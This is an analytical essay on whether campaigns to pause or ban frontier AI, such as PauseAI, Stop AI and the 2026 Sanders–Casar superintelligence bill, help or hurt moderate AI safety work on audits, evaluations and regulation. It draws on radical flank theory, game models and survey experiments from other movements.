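# Do campaigns to pause AI help or hurt moderate AI safety work?

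## What a radical flank is, and who the radicals and moderates are in AI

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking the danger seriously. He did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

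Most movements contain some people who ask for more than the rest do, or who act more disruptively. Sociologists call these people the movement's radical flank. A positive radical flank effect is a gain in support, money or concessions that the radicals cause for the moderates, and a negative one is a loss that they cause. If the call for a ban made Steinhauser's request easier for Congress to accept, the effect was positive. If it made members of Congress who dislike the ban distrust everyone who worries about superintelligence, including Steinhauser, the effect was negative. A gain that moderates make while radicals are active doesn't count if it was caused by something else, such as the release of an alarming new model.

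In AI, the radicals want governments or companies to stop developing the most capable systems, at least for a time. The moderates want to make AI safer through research, testing and regulation, and do not demand a general halt. The two camps largely share the fear that very capable AI could escape human control or do catastrophic harm, and many of their members know each other. Since 2023 they have argued about whether the radicals make the moderates' work easier or harder.

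### Where the idea comes from

The American political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in her 1975 book on the women's liberation movement. She applied it to groups whose goals went further than those of most feminist organisations, which could look respectable by comparison. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, summarise her finding that lesbian and socialist feminist groups increased the bargaining power of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women (NOW). Freeman (1978) later described a useful division of labour, "with pressure coming from one and conciliation from another", in which no group has to answer for what the others do.

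The sociologist Herbert Haines turned the phrase into a testable claim. In a 1984 article, and more fully in a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he argued that Black militants in the 1960s had helped the mainstream civil rights organisations, though many people believed the militants had hurt them by provoking a white backlash. His main evidence was that outside donors gave the moderates more money as the radicals grew more prominent. He named the phenomenon the radical flank effect.

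To make his argument, Haines had to decide which organisations were radical. He placed seven on a line from moderate to radical, with the National Urban League at the moderate end and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee at the radical end. Morgan (1990) reviewed the book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* and objected that Haines never made clear how he chose the seven. Haines's argument relies partly on the growing appeal of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, but he did not include either in his analysis of groups' income. Anyone who sorts AI organisations into radicals and moderates is open to the same objection, so they should state their criteria before naming the organisations.

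### Radical in agenda, radical in tactics

Chenoweth and Schock found that scholars had used "radical" in three ways. Some meant a group's methods, and ranked violence as more radical than nonviolent direct action, and direct action as more radical than conventional politics. Others meant how much change a group wants, and still others meant its rhetoric, ideology and willingness to compromise. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) require only that a radical flank be "perceptibly more radical" than other groups in its movement, in agenda, tactics or both. They add that real flanks usually combine the two, which is why earlier researchers had not tried to separate their effects.

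A group can use radical tactics to pursue a moderate agenda. Insulate Britain, a British climate group, blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, a modest demand for a climate group.

By contrast, PauseAI, the best-known international group campaigning for a halt, has a radical agenda but not radical tactics. Its stated aim is to halt frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose models) worldwide until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its code of conduct commits protesters to nonviolence and obeying the law, and describes violence as "the quickest way to undermine our message". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the group bars its members from any illegal activity.

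This affects how much we can learn about AI from other movements. Much of the evidence on radical flanks concerns riots, blockades, property damage or guns. Chenoweth and Schock, for instance, studied only armed flanks alongside unarmed campaigns that already wanted to remove a government or win independence. They held the size of the demand roughly constant and looked at the effect of violence. A study relevant to PauseAI would do nearly the opposite, comparing larger and smaller demands among groups that all use lawful methods.

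### The organisations

Judged separately on agenda and on tactics, the main organisations sort as follows.

| Organisation | What it wants | How it works | Radical agenda? | Radical tactics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A global halt to frontier development, secured by treaty | Lawful protest, letters, lobbying | Yes | No |
| Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco area | A permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans | Civil disobedience, including blockades | Yes | Yes |
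| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research nonprofit | An international agreement against building superintelligence | Papers, books, briefings | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support | Open letters, lobbying, grants | Yes | No |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Americans for Responsible Innovation; Alliance for Secure AI | Legal safeguards on AI | Lobbying, public communication | No | No |
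| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Sound measurement of what models can do | Tests of AI models, published research | No | No |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | State capacity to test and understand AI | Tests, research, advice | No | No |

PauseAI has reworded its demand over time. The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) would have banned training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers could guarantee their safety. A model counted as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and deployments, partly on the basis of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The radical programme therefore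 contains much of the moderate one, but PauseAI objects that testing alone is not enough.

The group is small. In 2026 two of its members, da Rui and Fournes, reported in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it had spent under $600,000 in total since 2023, across more than 15 countries, and that 300 people attended a London march they describe as the largest AI safety protest up to then. Its size matters for the word "perceptibly" in the definition above, because a flank that hardly anyone has noticed cannot do much to help or harm the reputation of moderate groups. Sanders can get attention without a march, so he may well be the more visible part of the flank.

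Da Rui and Fournes would reject the label "radical". They borrow four roles from the movement strategist Bill Moyer (Citizen, Reformer, Change Agent and Rebel) and claim the role of Change Agent, the organiser who moves the majority. They describe Rebels as people who build on general hostility to AI, and PauseAI will not ally with anyone it expects to foster violence. They also call the pause a means that they would give up for a better one, which makes them more open to compromise than the slogan suggests. Much of PauseAI's work is conventional. Its British branch sent a memo to every member of Parliament before a debate and drafted some of the speeches, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach, though outsiders can easily confuse the two.

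The same scheme puts MIRI among the Reformers, because it drafts policy and talks to officials. The label fits those methods but is misleading about MIRI's demands, since few street protesters ask for as much. Under the agreement that MIRI's *Summary* sets out, the rules would cover computing clusters equivalent to sixteen or more of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny by industry standards. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add legal bans on research that advances toward superintelligence, and concede that the political will for these measures does not yet exist.

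FLI is harder to place because its best-known demands are radical, but its daily work often looks like that of the moderates. It organised the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and in October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence. It also lobbies on ordinary legislation, and its head of European policy spoke at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, alongside one of the chief architects of the EU's AI Act. Stop AI is the clearest case of a group that is radical in both its demands and its methods. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. Stop AI practises civil disobedience but has publicly condemned violence.

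Among the moderates, the Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance try to persuade legislators and voters. METR and the government institutes do not campaign in this way, but they count as moderates because of the safety work they do. They have more to lose from a quarrel with the companies, because an evaluator usually needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release. The government institutes are also part of governments that both radicals and moderates are trying to influence.

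### Radical to whom, and when

These placements can change. In Haines's 2013 encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, radicalism depends on how much legitimacy the relevant outsiders grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. Morgan cites Haines's reminder that Americans once considered the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People radical, though it was a leading moderate organisation in the 1960s. In Freeman's essay on the women's movement, NOW was the respectable reform group, but feminists in the Republican Party thought it so far to the left that its presence at the party's 1976 convention would taint them. They asked NOW to leave, and it did.

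The superintelligence bill divided its audiences in much the same way. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank, said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake". But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill's text, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the heads of several AI companies in its support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called in 2023 for coordination among the leading developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was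 "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both statements depend on others acting too, and neither man was endorsing the bill. Still, a demand they would accept on conditions is not as radical to them as it is to ITIF.

Who counts as radical or moderate depends on the date as much as on the audience. When Sanders called for an outright ban in September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to do so. Moderates' positions change too, and they can include strong demands. Steinhauser called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between the United States and China to end their AI race three weeks before he asked for a more measured approach. The same demand can also become more radical as the technology advances. A ban on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have stopped the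 next generation of models in 2023, but in late 2026 it would stop nearly everything the leading companies train.

### Four audiences and three outcomes

A single verdict on whether radicals "help" is likely to mislead, because the same demand can seem sensible to one audience and absurd to another. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* summarises a paper recommending research on the effects on governments, the public and the corporate world. For AI, machine learning researchers should be added as a fourth audience, because they build the models and design the tests, and a safety field that they regard as cranky will have trouble recruiting them. Companies matter because they decide whether to open their models to outside testers.

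Moderates stand to gain or lose mainly in funding, evaluations and regulation. Funding means grants, donations and public budgets for safety research, testing and advocacy. Success in evaluations means that testers get real access to models and that someone acts on the results. Regulation means binding rules on developers, so a bill that dies in committee does not count. Funding should count for less than the other two. Chenoweth and Schock criticise earlier work, including Haines's, for treating money and attention as success, when a movement can gain both and still lose. In AI too, funding is a means, while evaluations and regulation are closer to what the moderates want.

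Public support is not on the list of outcomes because it matters mostly through its effect on the other audiences. For example, Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position at their Brussels conference but asked for more public support.

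## Theory: how a demand to halt AI could help or hurt moderates

Suppose moderates have persuaded a legislator to introduce a bill requiring independent audits of frontier AI models, while a pause campaign demands that nobody build such models. The campaign could help or hurt the bill's chances in several ways, some of which could operate at once. Each would leave different evidence, so researchers can look for them separately.

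### How the campaign could help

The best-known possibility is the contrast effect. An audit requirement looks mild beside a global halt, so a voter who would have called it excessive may now call it a sensible compromise. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) explain this through identification, the feeling that a group's members are like oneself. When a more extreme group appears alongside a moderate one, observers identify more with the moderates, so they become more willing to join them or give them money. Dasch and colleagues expected this mainly among people with some sympathy for the cause, since a firm opponent won't join either group.

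If the contrast effect applies to AI policy, people who have just heard about a proposed ban should rate audits as more reasonable than people who haven't. A general rise in support for audits during a pause campaign would not be enough to show the effect.

Legislators who think AI audits are a waste of money may still require them to head off a ban. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt (2023) argue that radicals and moderates each supply something the other lacks. Radicals create pressure, but they are poor negotiating partners and ask for more than an official can give. Moderates ask for something the official could grant, but give the official little reason to act. They cite the example of Staples, the office-supplies chain. After the Rainforest Action Network protested against Staples and called for a boycott over deforestation in Indonesia, the company responded by cooperating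 with the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund.

If the threat of an AI ban makes moderate proposals more appealing, officials or companies should take up an audit proposal they had long ignored soon after a ban begins to look possible. Their memos, testimony or later interviews should show that they backed audits to avoid something worse. They should also lose interest in audits if the pause campaign collapses.

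The campaign could also help by getting people to talk about AI risk. A legislator who has never thought about frontier AI is unlikely to vote for audits, however reasonable they look. Protests and startling demands make news more easily than comments on a draft testing standard. Some of the people who first hear about the issue this way may go on to work for moderate groups. Chenoweth and Schock list a related mechanism, in which militants spread a culture of opposition that makes it easier for others to mobilise. We would expect moderate AI groups to receive more applicants, donations and invitations to testify after a prominent pause event, and many of the newcomers to trace their interest to it.

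### How it could hurt

Discredit by association is the opposite of the contrast effect. The demand for a halt makes everyone who worries about AI look extreme, instead of making the audit bill look mild. Sometimes this happens because few voters can tell one AI safety group from another, but it can also be deliberate. Grandy and Hiatt describe how politicians stigmatise a whole category of activists to dismiss the moderates in it. For example, after militants burned down abortion clinics in the United States, politicians used the violence to discredit moderate anti-abortion groups.

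Opponents of an AI audit bill might call it the first step towards a ban. The charge would have some basis, because evaluations were part of PauseAI's own 2024 proposal. But opponents would attack the bill anyway, so their attacks are weak evidence that the pause campaign did harm. It would be better evidence if wavering legislators withdrew their support and gave the campaign as their reason, or if companies began asking outside testers about their ties to it.

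A demand to halt AI could hurt moderates through political polarisation. If prominent politicians in one party adopt the demand, supporters of the other party may turn against anything that sounds related, including audits. Average support for audits might not change, because gains in one party could offset losses in the other, but a bill that needs votes from both would still be harder to pass. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing each party's views on audits before and after a politician adopted the demand, and by checking whether moderate bills were losing sponsors from the other party.

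Authorities may also respond to radicals by repressing the whole movement. The British campaign Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, formed in 1999 to close a large animal-testing laboratory, had an open wing that held protests and a covert wing that attacked executives and sabotaged property. According to Faunalytics, the police targeted moderates who had not denounced the covert wing. The moderates were easier to find, and the authorities treated them as the organisers.

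Repression of AI moderates would probably take milder forms, such as investigations of their funding or companies cutting off testers' access to models. This would count as a negative radical flank effect only if the radicals' actions were the real reason for the repression and its targets included people who took no part in those actions. PauseAI's lawful methods give authorities less of a pretext than Stop AI's blockades do.

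Finally, the radicals may draw attention away from the moderate proposal. A legislative committee has limited time, and a hearing about banning superintelligence may displace one about audits. Donors who would have paid for technical testing may also fund a ban campaign instead if they decide it is more urgent. News coverage of AI risk could rise while coverage of audits fell, so a count of all articles about AI risk would be a poor measure of whether moderates had benefited. Better evidence would be what reporters ask moderates about and where the campaign's donors gave before.

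These effects can cancel out. Chenoweth and Schock note that a radical flank with no visible overall effect may have helped in some cases and hurt in others, or done both within a single campaign. Other factors may also have decided the outcome. If support for audits stayed flat through a year of pause protests, the protests might have had no effect, or they might have done a lot of good and an equal amount of harm.

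### Gupta's game

In 2002, the political scientist Devashree Gupta analysed when radicals help or hurt moderates as a game between the moderates and an authority, such as a government, that can grant what they want. Rooney (2024) applies Gupta's theory to the American civil rights movement in a bachelor's thesis, *Harmony in Discord*, and sets out two preconditions. The movement must contain rival groups, and the authority must distinguish between them, because otherwise it cannot reward one and exclude another.

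The moderates move first and decide whether to set themselves apart from the radicals, for example by condemning them publicly or by working through official channels. The authority then decides whether to make concessions. If it refuses, the outcome depends on whether it is strong enough to withstand the movement.

| Moderates' choice | Authority's choice | Authority's strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
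| Differentiate | Concede | Strong or weak | Moderates gain and radicals lose |
| Differentiate | Refuse | Strong | Both lose, because the authority represses the whole movement |
| Differentiate | Refuse | Weak | Radicals gain and moderates lose |
| Do not differentiate | Concede | Strong or weak | Both gain |
| Do not differentiate | Refuse | Strong | Both lose, because the authority represses the whole movement |
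| Do not differentiate | Refuse | Weak | Both gain, because the movement wins as a whole |

Gupta uses "positive radical flank effect" only when moderates gain at the radicals' expense. This is narrower than the definition used so far, which doesn't require the radicals to lose. An audit law that pleased both PauseAI and the moderates could therefore count as a positive effect under the broader definition but not under Gupta's.

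The authority's strength determines what happens after it refuses a demand. A strong authority can refuse and defeat the whole movement, so it has little reason to concede unless it would lose little by doing so. A weak authority that refuses the moderates may face stronger radicals later. It would rather make a deal with the moderates, provided it can tell them apart from the radicals and believes the deal will ease the pressure.

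Differentiation is risky for moderates, however. If they break with the radicals and a weak authority still refuses, they lose, whereas they would have shared in the movement's victory if they had stayed with the radicals. If the authority is strong and certain to refuse, the choice makes no difference within the game. Rooney notes that outside the game, moderates who distance themselves from the radicals risk losing support for the movement as a whole.

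In this game, "strong" means able to refuse a demand without unacceptable consequences. By that standard, governments look strong against a group as small as PauseAI. They could become weaker if an AI accident alarmed the public or if voters began to punish inaction. Under this model, AI moderates therefore have little reason to expect the campaign's present strength alone to win concessions. The model leaves out how the radicals might respond to being disowned. They might moderate their demands or turn on the people who disowned them.

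### When an audit law becomes worth passing

A simple inequality shows how the threat of a larger campaign and the fear of association pull against each other. Imagine a legislature that cares only about its own costs and benefits. It passes an audit law if

pL > c + d

Here p is the chance that the pause campaign grows into a serious political force if the legislature does nothing, and L is the loss the legislature would suffer if it did. The downside of the law itself is c, including expense, effort and annoyed companies, and the downside of seeming to side with the movement is d. Rooney similarly distinguishes the direct downside of a concession from the indirect downside of offending one's own supporters.

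Suppose, for illustration, that L = 8 and c = 3. If p = 0.2, the expected loss from doing nothing is 1.6, which is less than the cost of the law, so the legislature does nothing. If protests raise p to 0.5, the expected loss rises to 4, and the law is worth passing if d = 0. But if the same protests have made audits look like a radical cause, so that d = 1.5, the total cost is 4.5 and the law fails.

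In that last case, the campaign did bring the law closer to passing, reducing its shortfall from 1.4 to 0.5. A small further change could now tip the decision, but someone who looked only at which bills passed would see no effect.

The other mechanisms fit into the same inequality. A contrast effect would lower c if it made the audits seem less burdensome, and clear differentiation would lower d. Polarisation would raise d for legislators in one party, perhaps enough to outweigh any increase in p. An authority that is stronger in Gupta's sense has a smaller L because it can cope with a larger campaign.

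The inequality also assumes, optimistically, that passing the audit law removes the threat. Grandy and Hiatt think that concessions to moderates are often enough to discourage further attacks by radicals. That is doubtful in AI, because PauseAI objects that testing alone isn't enough. Suppose the law reduced the campaign's chance of growing from 0.5 to 0.2 instead of to zero. The benefit would then be 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, which is less than the law's cost of 3 even with no stigma. A legislature that expects the radicals to keep campaigning whatever it does has little reason to pass the audit law to appease them.

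### Does AI politics meet the conditions for a positive effect?

Researchers have proposed that radicals are more likely to help moderates when the moderates clearly distinguish themselves from the radicals, especially when the government is weak. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, found that conflict inside the Texas women's movement could benefit activists seeking an Equal Legal Rights Amendment between the late 1950s and early 1970s. As Chenoweth and Schock summarise the case, moderates could appeal to political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

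AI politics only partly meets this condition. Steinhauser's response to the superintelligence bill was a clear enough signal. But the camps overlap, and an official who meets FLI's staff may reasonably wonder whether they really want a ban or ordinary regulation. A legislator may also not know that evaluators such as METR do different work from pause campaigners.

Existing momentum toward reform is also supposed to help. If change already seems likely, a government may accept moderate reforms to quiet the radicals. AI regulation has some momentum, most obviously in the EU, which already has an AI Act. In the United States, a bill to ban superintelligence has been introduced in Congress, but that doesn't mean Congress is about to pass anything. Momentum also makes the radicals' contribution harder to measure, because moderate reforms might have passed anyway.

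The timing of radical activity may matter too. Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in a 2004 conference paper that radicals help most at the peak of a protest cycle, before the movement has won concessions, and can damage moderates' image once activism declines. AI protest appears to be at an early stage, judging by the small size of its marches. This is probably favourable, but it's hard to identify a peak before it has passed. If pause protests dwindled while governments were still negotiating the details of audits, the demand for a halt could hurt moderates more.

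Low polarisation makes it harder for a strong opposing side to use the radicals against the moderates. AI could easily become more polarised, because the superintelligence bill's two sponsors both come from the political left and opponents could present the fear of superintelligence as a left-wing cause. But some employees of leading AI companies also endorsed the bill, and they are hard to place on either side of a partisan fight, and disagreement about AI need not follow party lines.

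The effect may also depend on how strong the radical flank is. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference abstract about the Israeli settlement movement, proposes that weak radical flanks help their movements, while strong ones damage their credibility, confuse their message and provoke a backlash. By this account, the radicals helped expand Israeli control of West Bank territory in 1967–1983 and after 1997, when they were weak. In 1990–1996, when they were strong, they hurt the settlers' reputation and election prospects. This is weak evidence for predictions about lawful AI campaigners, because it comes from one movement, many of whose radicals used violence.

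Still, in the audit example, a stronger campaign raises p, which helps moderates, but may also raise d, which hurts them. PauseAI is small enough to be useful on this theory, although it may be too small for many legislators to notice. Sanders's support makes the demand for a halt more visible, which could raise both p and d.

### Why companies and officials may respond differently from the public

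Most people will never meet a pause campaigner or an evaluator, so they respond to a general impression. It therefore matters a lot whether they identify with a group and whether they confuse one group with another. Companies and officials deal with particular organisations and can usually tell them apart. They also have something specific to gain or lose from a concession, so the threat radicals pose may matter more to them than how reasonable moderates look by comparison.

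*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models how a confrontational activist can help a cooperative one win reforms from companies. The cooperative activist will endorse one of two companies and protect it from attack, while the confrontational activist will campaign against the other. The companies compete for the endorsement by offering reforms. In the simplest version, each offers reforms worth r + h, where r is the benefit of the endorsement and h is the harm the campaign would do. If r is $20, raising h from $30 to $52 raises the offer from $50 to $72.

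The researchers then assigned people recruited online to these roles in a story about internet privacy, and obtained 837 usable responses. Players in the role of a company offered the cooperative activist more as the threat grew, though $8 to $14 less than the model predicted. The researchers excluded players who lowered their offers when the threat increased, so this result is weaker support for the model than it sounds. Players' perceptions and attitudes had little effect on the competition for the endorsement. The money at stake mattered more, as one would expect if threat drives companies' behaviour more than contrast does.

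About two-thirds of the players in the cooperative role also gave some of their own money to the confrontational campaign. In the game this could be a good investment, since a greater threat brought better offers. A moderate AI group that did the same would take a larger risk, because companies that discovered the payment might stop treating the group as separate from the campaign.

Applying the model to AI raises another problem. Companies in the model make large offers because the cooperative activist can protect them from the hostile one, but PauseAI will still want an AI company to stop even if it opens its models to METR. If the hostile campaign does the same harm whether or not a company cooperates, h drops out of the calculation and the company should offer only r, or $20 in the example. Pause campaigners could restore some of the incentive by putting less pressure on companies that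 accept serious testing, but they might see this as rewarding the development they want to halt.

The animal-testing case shows that the same tactics can move businesses and alienate the public. Faunalytics reports that many businesses cut ties with the laboratory and gave ethical reasons, while people at the laboratory said the businesses were afraid of attack. Public approval of the campaign fell as violence increased, which made it easier for the government to repress the campaign. Once repression had weakened the threat, businesses began to return. A lawful pause campaign cannot create that kind of fear, so it must put pressure on companies through bad publicity, difficulty in hiring or the prospect of regulation, all of which depend partly on public opinion.

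The effect can also depend on how much discretion officials have. Grandy and Hiatt examined 778 applications to license hydroelectric plants in the United States from 1987 to 2019, counting protests as radical tactics and formal objections as moderate ones. The combination of the two delayed approval by 90%, or about 1,526 days at the average waiting time, where regulators had wide discretion. Where regulators had little, it was associated with approval 33% faster, which was worse for the activists. Across all applications, the combination had no clear effect.

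The study's explanation is that regulators with wide discretion must answer for their own decisions. Protest threatens their reputation, and they can protect it by conceding to moderates. Regulators with little discretion can blame the legislators who wrote the rules, and those legislators can dismiss a small group of activists as extremists without risking many votes. The study cannot rule out that unusual projects attracted both radical and moderate opposition, and its result for regulators with little discretion comes from only 187 applications. But it is closer to the AI case than research on armed groups is, because the radicals it covers mostly protested and asked regulators to refuse a project outright.

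A pause campaign might therefore hurt an audit bill in Congress while helping moderates at an agency that already has the power to decide what counts as an adequate evaluation. Average reactions are also less informative for a few decision-makers than for the public. A protest that turns 2% of voters against audits may have little effect on moderates, but if one leading company stops giving METR access to its models, METR may be unable to test some of the world's most capable systems.

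## Controlled experiments on radical and moderate activists

The contrast effect is the easiest of these mechanisms to test. Researchers show everyone the same description of a moderate group, but randomly vary what people read beforehand about a second group in the same movement. If people rate the moderates higher after reading about radicals, the radicals caused the difference. As of December 2026, no published experiment of this kind appears to cover AI campaigners. The evidence comes from animal rights and climate activism, and most of it concerns tactics that PauseAI doesn't use.

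### Separating tactics from demands

Simpson and colleagues ran two such experiments online, with a total of 2,772 participants. The first was about animal rights and had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. They began by reading about an activist group whose demands and methods the researchers varied independently. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to the human use of animal products. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

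Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations to raise awareness of how farms treat animals. Participants rated how much they supported this group and identified with it on seven-point scales.

The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. Simpson and colleagues preregistered its hypotheses and methods before collecting data. This time the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its activists either marched and taught, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully. Participants rated the moderate group on 100-point scales.

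The table shows average support for the moderate group in each version. It also lists the closest AI counterpart to the group that participants read about first.

| First group's demands | First group's methods | Closest AI counterpart | Support for moderates, animal rights (of 7) | Support for moderates, climate (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | A second moderate group | 4.90 | 68.4 |
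| Moderate | Radical | None of the main organisations | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Moderate | PauseAI | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | Stop AI, though it condemns violence | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Across both kinds of demand, radical methods raised support for the moderate climate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person who had read about radical methods and one who hadn't, the first would rate the moderate group higher about 54% of the time. Willingness to sign the group's petition or attend its events rose by a similar amount.

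Radical demands made almost no difference to support, about 0.04 points out of seven in the first experiment and 0.5 out of 100 in the second. People in the animal rights experiment identified somewhat more with the moderates after reading about a group with radical demands, which was the only hint of a benefit. That result did not clearly recur in the larger climate experiment.

Participants' ratings fit the expected sequence, in which moderates look less radical beside stone-throwers, so people identify with them more and then support them more. But Simpson and colleagues measured the middle steps without manipulating them, so some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it. The climate experiment also showed a slight sign that radicals discredit moderates by association. After the analysis controlled for how popular participants believed the moderates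 to be, the remaining effect of radical methods on support was negative, though the benefits outweighed it.

The gain was limited to the moderate organisation. Reading about radical methods did not change people's support for climate policies or their willingness to eat less meat. This matters for AI moderates, who want audits and regulation more than popularity. A voter could come to like the Alliance for Secure AI more without becoming more supportive of an audit bill.

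### What the result means for a lawful pause campaign

The best-known experimental evidence for a positive radical flank effect concerns tactics such as bloodying trucks and throwing stones. It is weak evidence that PauseAI helps moderates by demanding a halt, because the part of the experiments that most resembles PauseAI found no clear effect on support.

That doesn't show that radical demands have no effect, because the change in demands was a much weaker treatment than the change in methods. Participants did notice the radical demands. But relative to the spread of people's ratings, the change in methods altered how radical the first group's methods seemed more than twice as much as the change in demands altered how radical its demands seemed.

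The comparison closest to PauseAI is narrower than the one Simpson and colleagues reported. It excludes the groups with radical methods and compares how moderates did beside a peaceful group with radical demands and beside a peaceful group with moderate ones. They did better beside the group with radical demands, by 0.22 points out of seven on one measure and 1.8 out of 100 on the other. If each version had about the same number of readers, the two gains average roughly 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.19. The true effect could be zero, or as large as the effect of radical methods. Because it is easy to find patterns by picking rows from a table after seeing the results, this finding supports little more than running a larger experiment.

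The experiments are more reassuring about whether radicals harm moderates. Radical demands were very unpopular. In the animal rights experiment, they cut support for the group making them from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop that radical methods caused. But the demands didn't reduce support for the moderates. If the public reacts to AI activism the same way, PauseAI could be widely disliked without hurting moderate AI safety groups.

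However, nobody in these experiments tried to discredit the moderates by linking them to the radicals. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. Opponents of an AI audit bill could well make that claim about the bill's supporters and the people campaigning for a pause.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that methods mattered more than stated aims because actions are tangible, while groups word those aims to look good. If they are right, a demand might have more effect once it is more than a mission statement. Sanders and Casar's bill is an action by two members of Congress, so it might make audits look mild even though a line on PauseAI's website does not, but nobody has tested this.

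### Sympathy and shared history

Dasch and colleagues varied only the protesters' methods, and their fictional radicals were violent. Their two experiments are therefore weak evidence about PauseAI, but they help to show when the contrast effect appears. Participants read a fake newspaper article about a larger and a smaller group of protesters. Both groups were peaceful in one version and violent in another. In a third, the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one was violent. The article described the peaceful larger group the same way whether the smaller group was peaceful or violent, so any difference in the larger group's ratings came from the smaller group's methods.

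In the British experiment, which had 485 participants, the groups were protesting against a university's decision to offer less environmentally friendly food at catered events. The violent group harassed people who ignored its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of seven when it was presented alongside the violent group, compared with 3.36 alongside another peaceful group. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times the effect that Simpson and colleagues found.

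The American experiment, with 455 participants, concerned a campaign to ban fracking. The violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the peaceful group was only slightly higher beside the violent group, at 3.83 compared with 3.56, a difference small enough to be chance. The contrast mostly hurt the violent group, whose support was 1.91 beside peaceful protesters and 2.70 beside other violent ones.

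These results conflict less than they seem to, and only the British one is unusual. The American gain of 0.16 standard deviations is close to what Simpson and colleagues found, but that comparison had only about 300 people, which gave it roughly a one in four chance of detecting an effect that small.

Prior sympathy may explain part of the difference. In the American experiment, people with strong environmental sympathies supported the peaceful group about half a point more when it appeared beside violent protesters. People with weak sympathies showed no such gain. This contrast could be due to chance, so it is only suggestive. But in the British sample fewer than 7% scored at or below the midpoint on sympathy, so the effect should be strongest in the kind of people who made up nearly all of that sample. If the same holds for AI, contrast with radicals would win moderates more support from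 people who already worry about AI than from sceptics.

Dasch and colleagues suggest another possible reason. In the American article, the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. Perhaps readers are slower to credit moderates who used to belong to the same organisation as the radicals. That would hurt AI moderates, many of whom have known the pause campaigners for years.

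### Experiments in which disruptive protest did harm

Two of the researchers behind the positive result had earlier published an apparently opposite result. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six, people supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme methods, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and in five they also supported the movement's central cause less.

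Extreme protests lost support even among people who shared the protesters' politics. According to Nittle (2021), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, conservatives turned against anti-abortion protesters who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals turned against protesters who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme methods, and the activists expected such methods to increase popular support. Campaigners are evidently not very reliable judges of how the public sees them.

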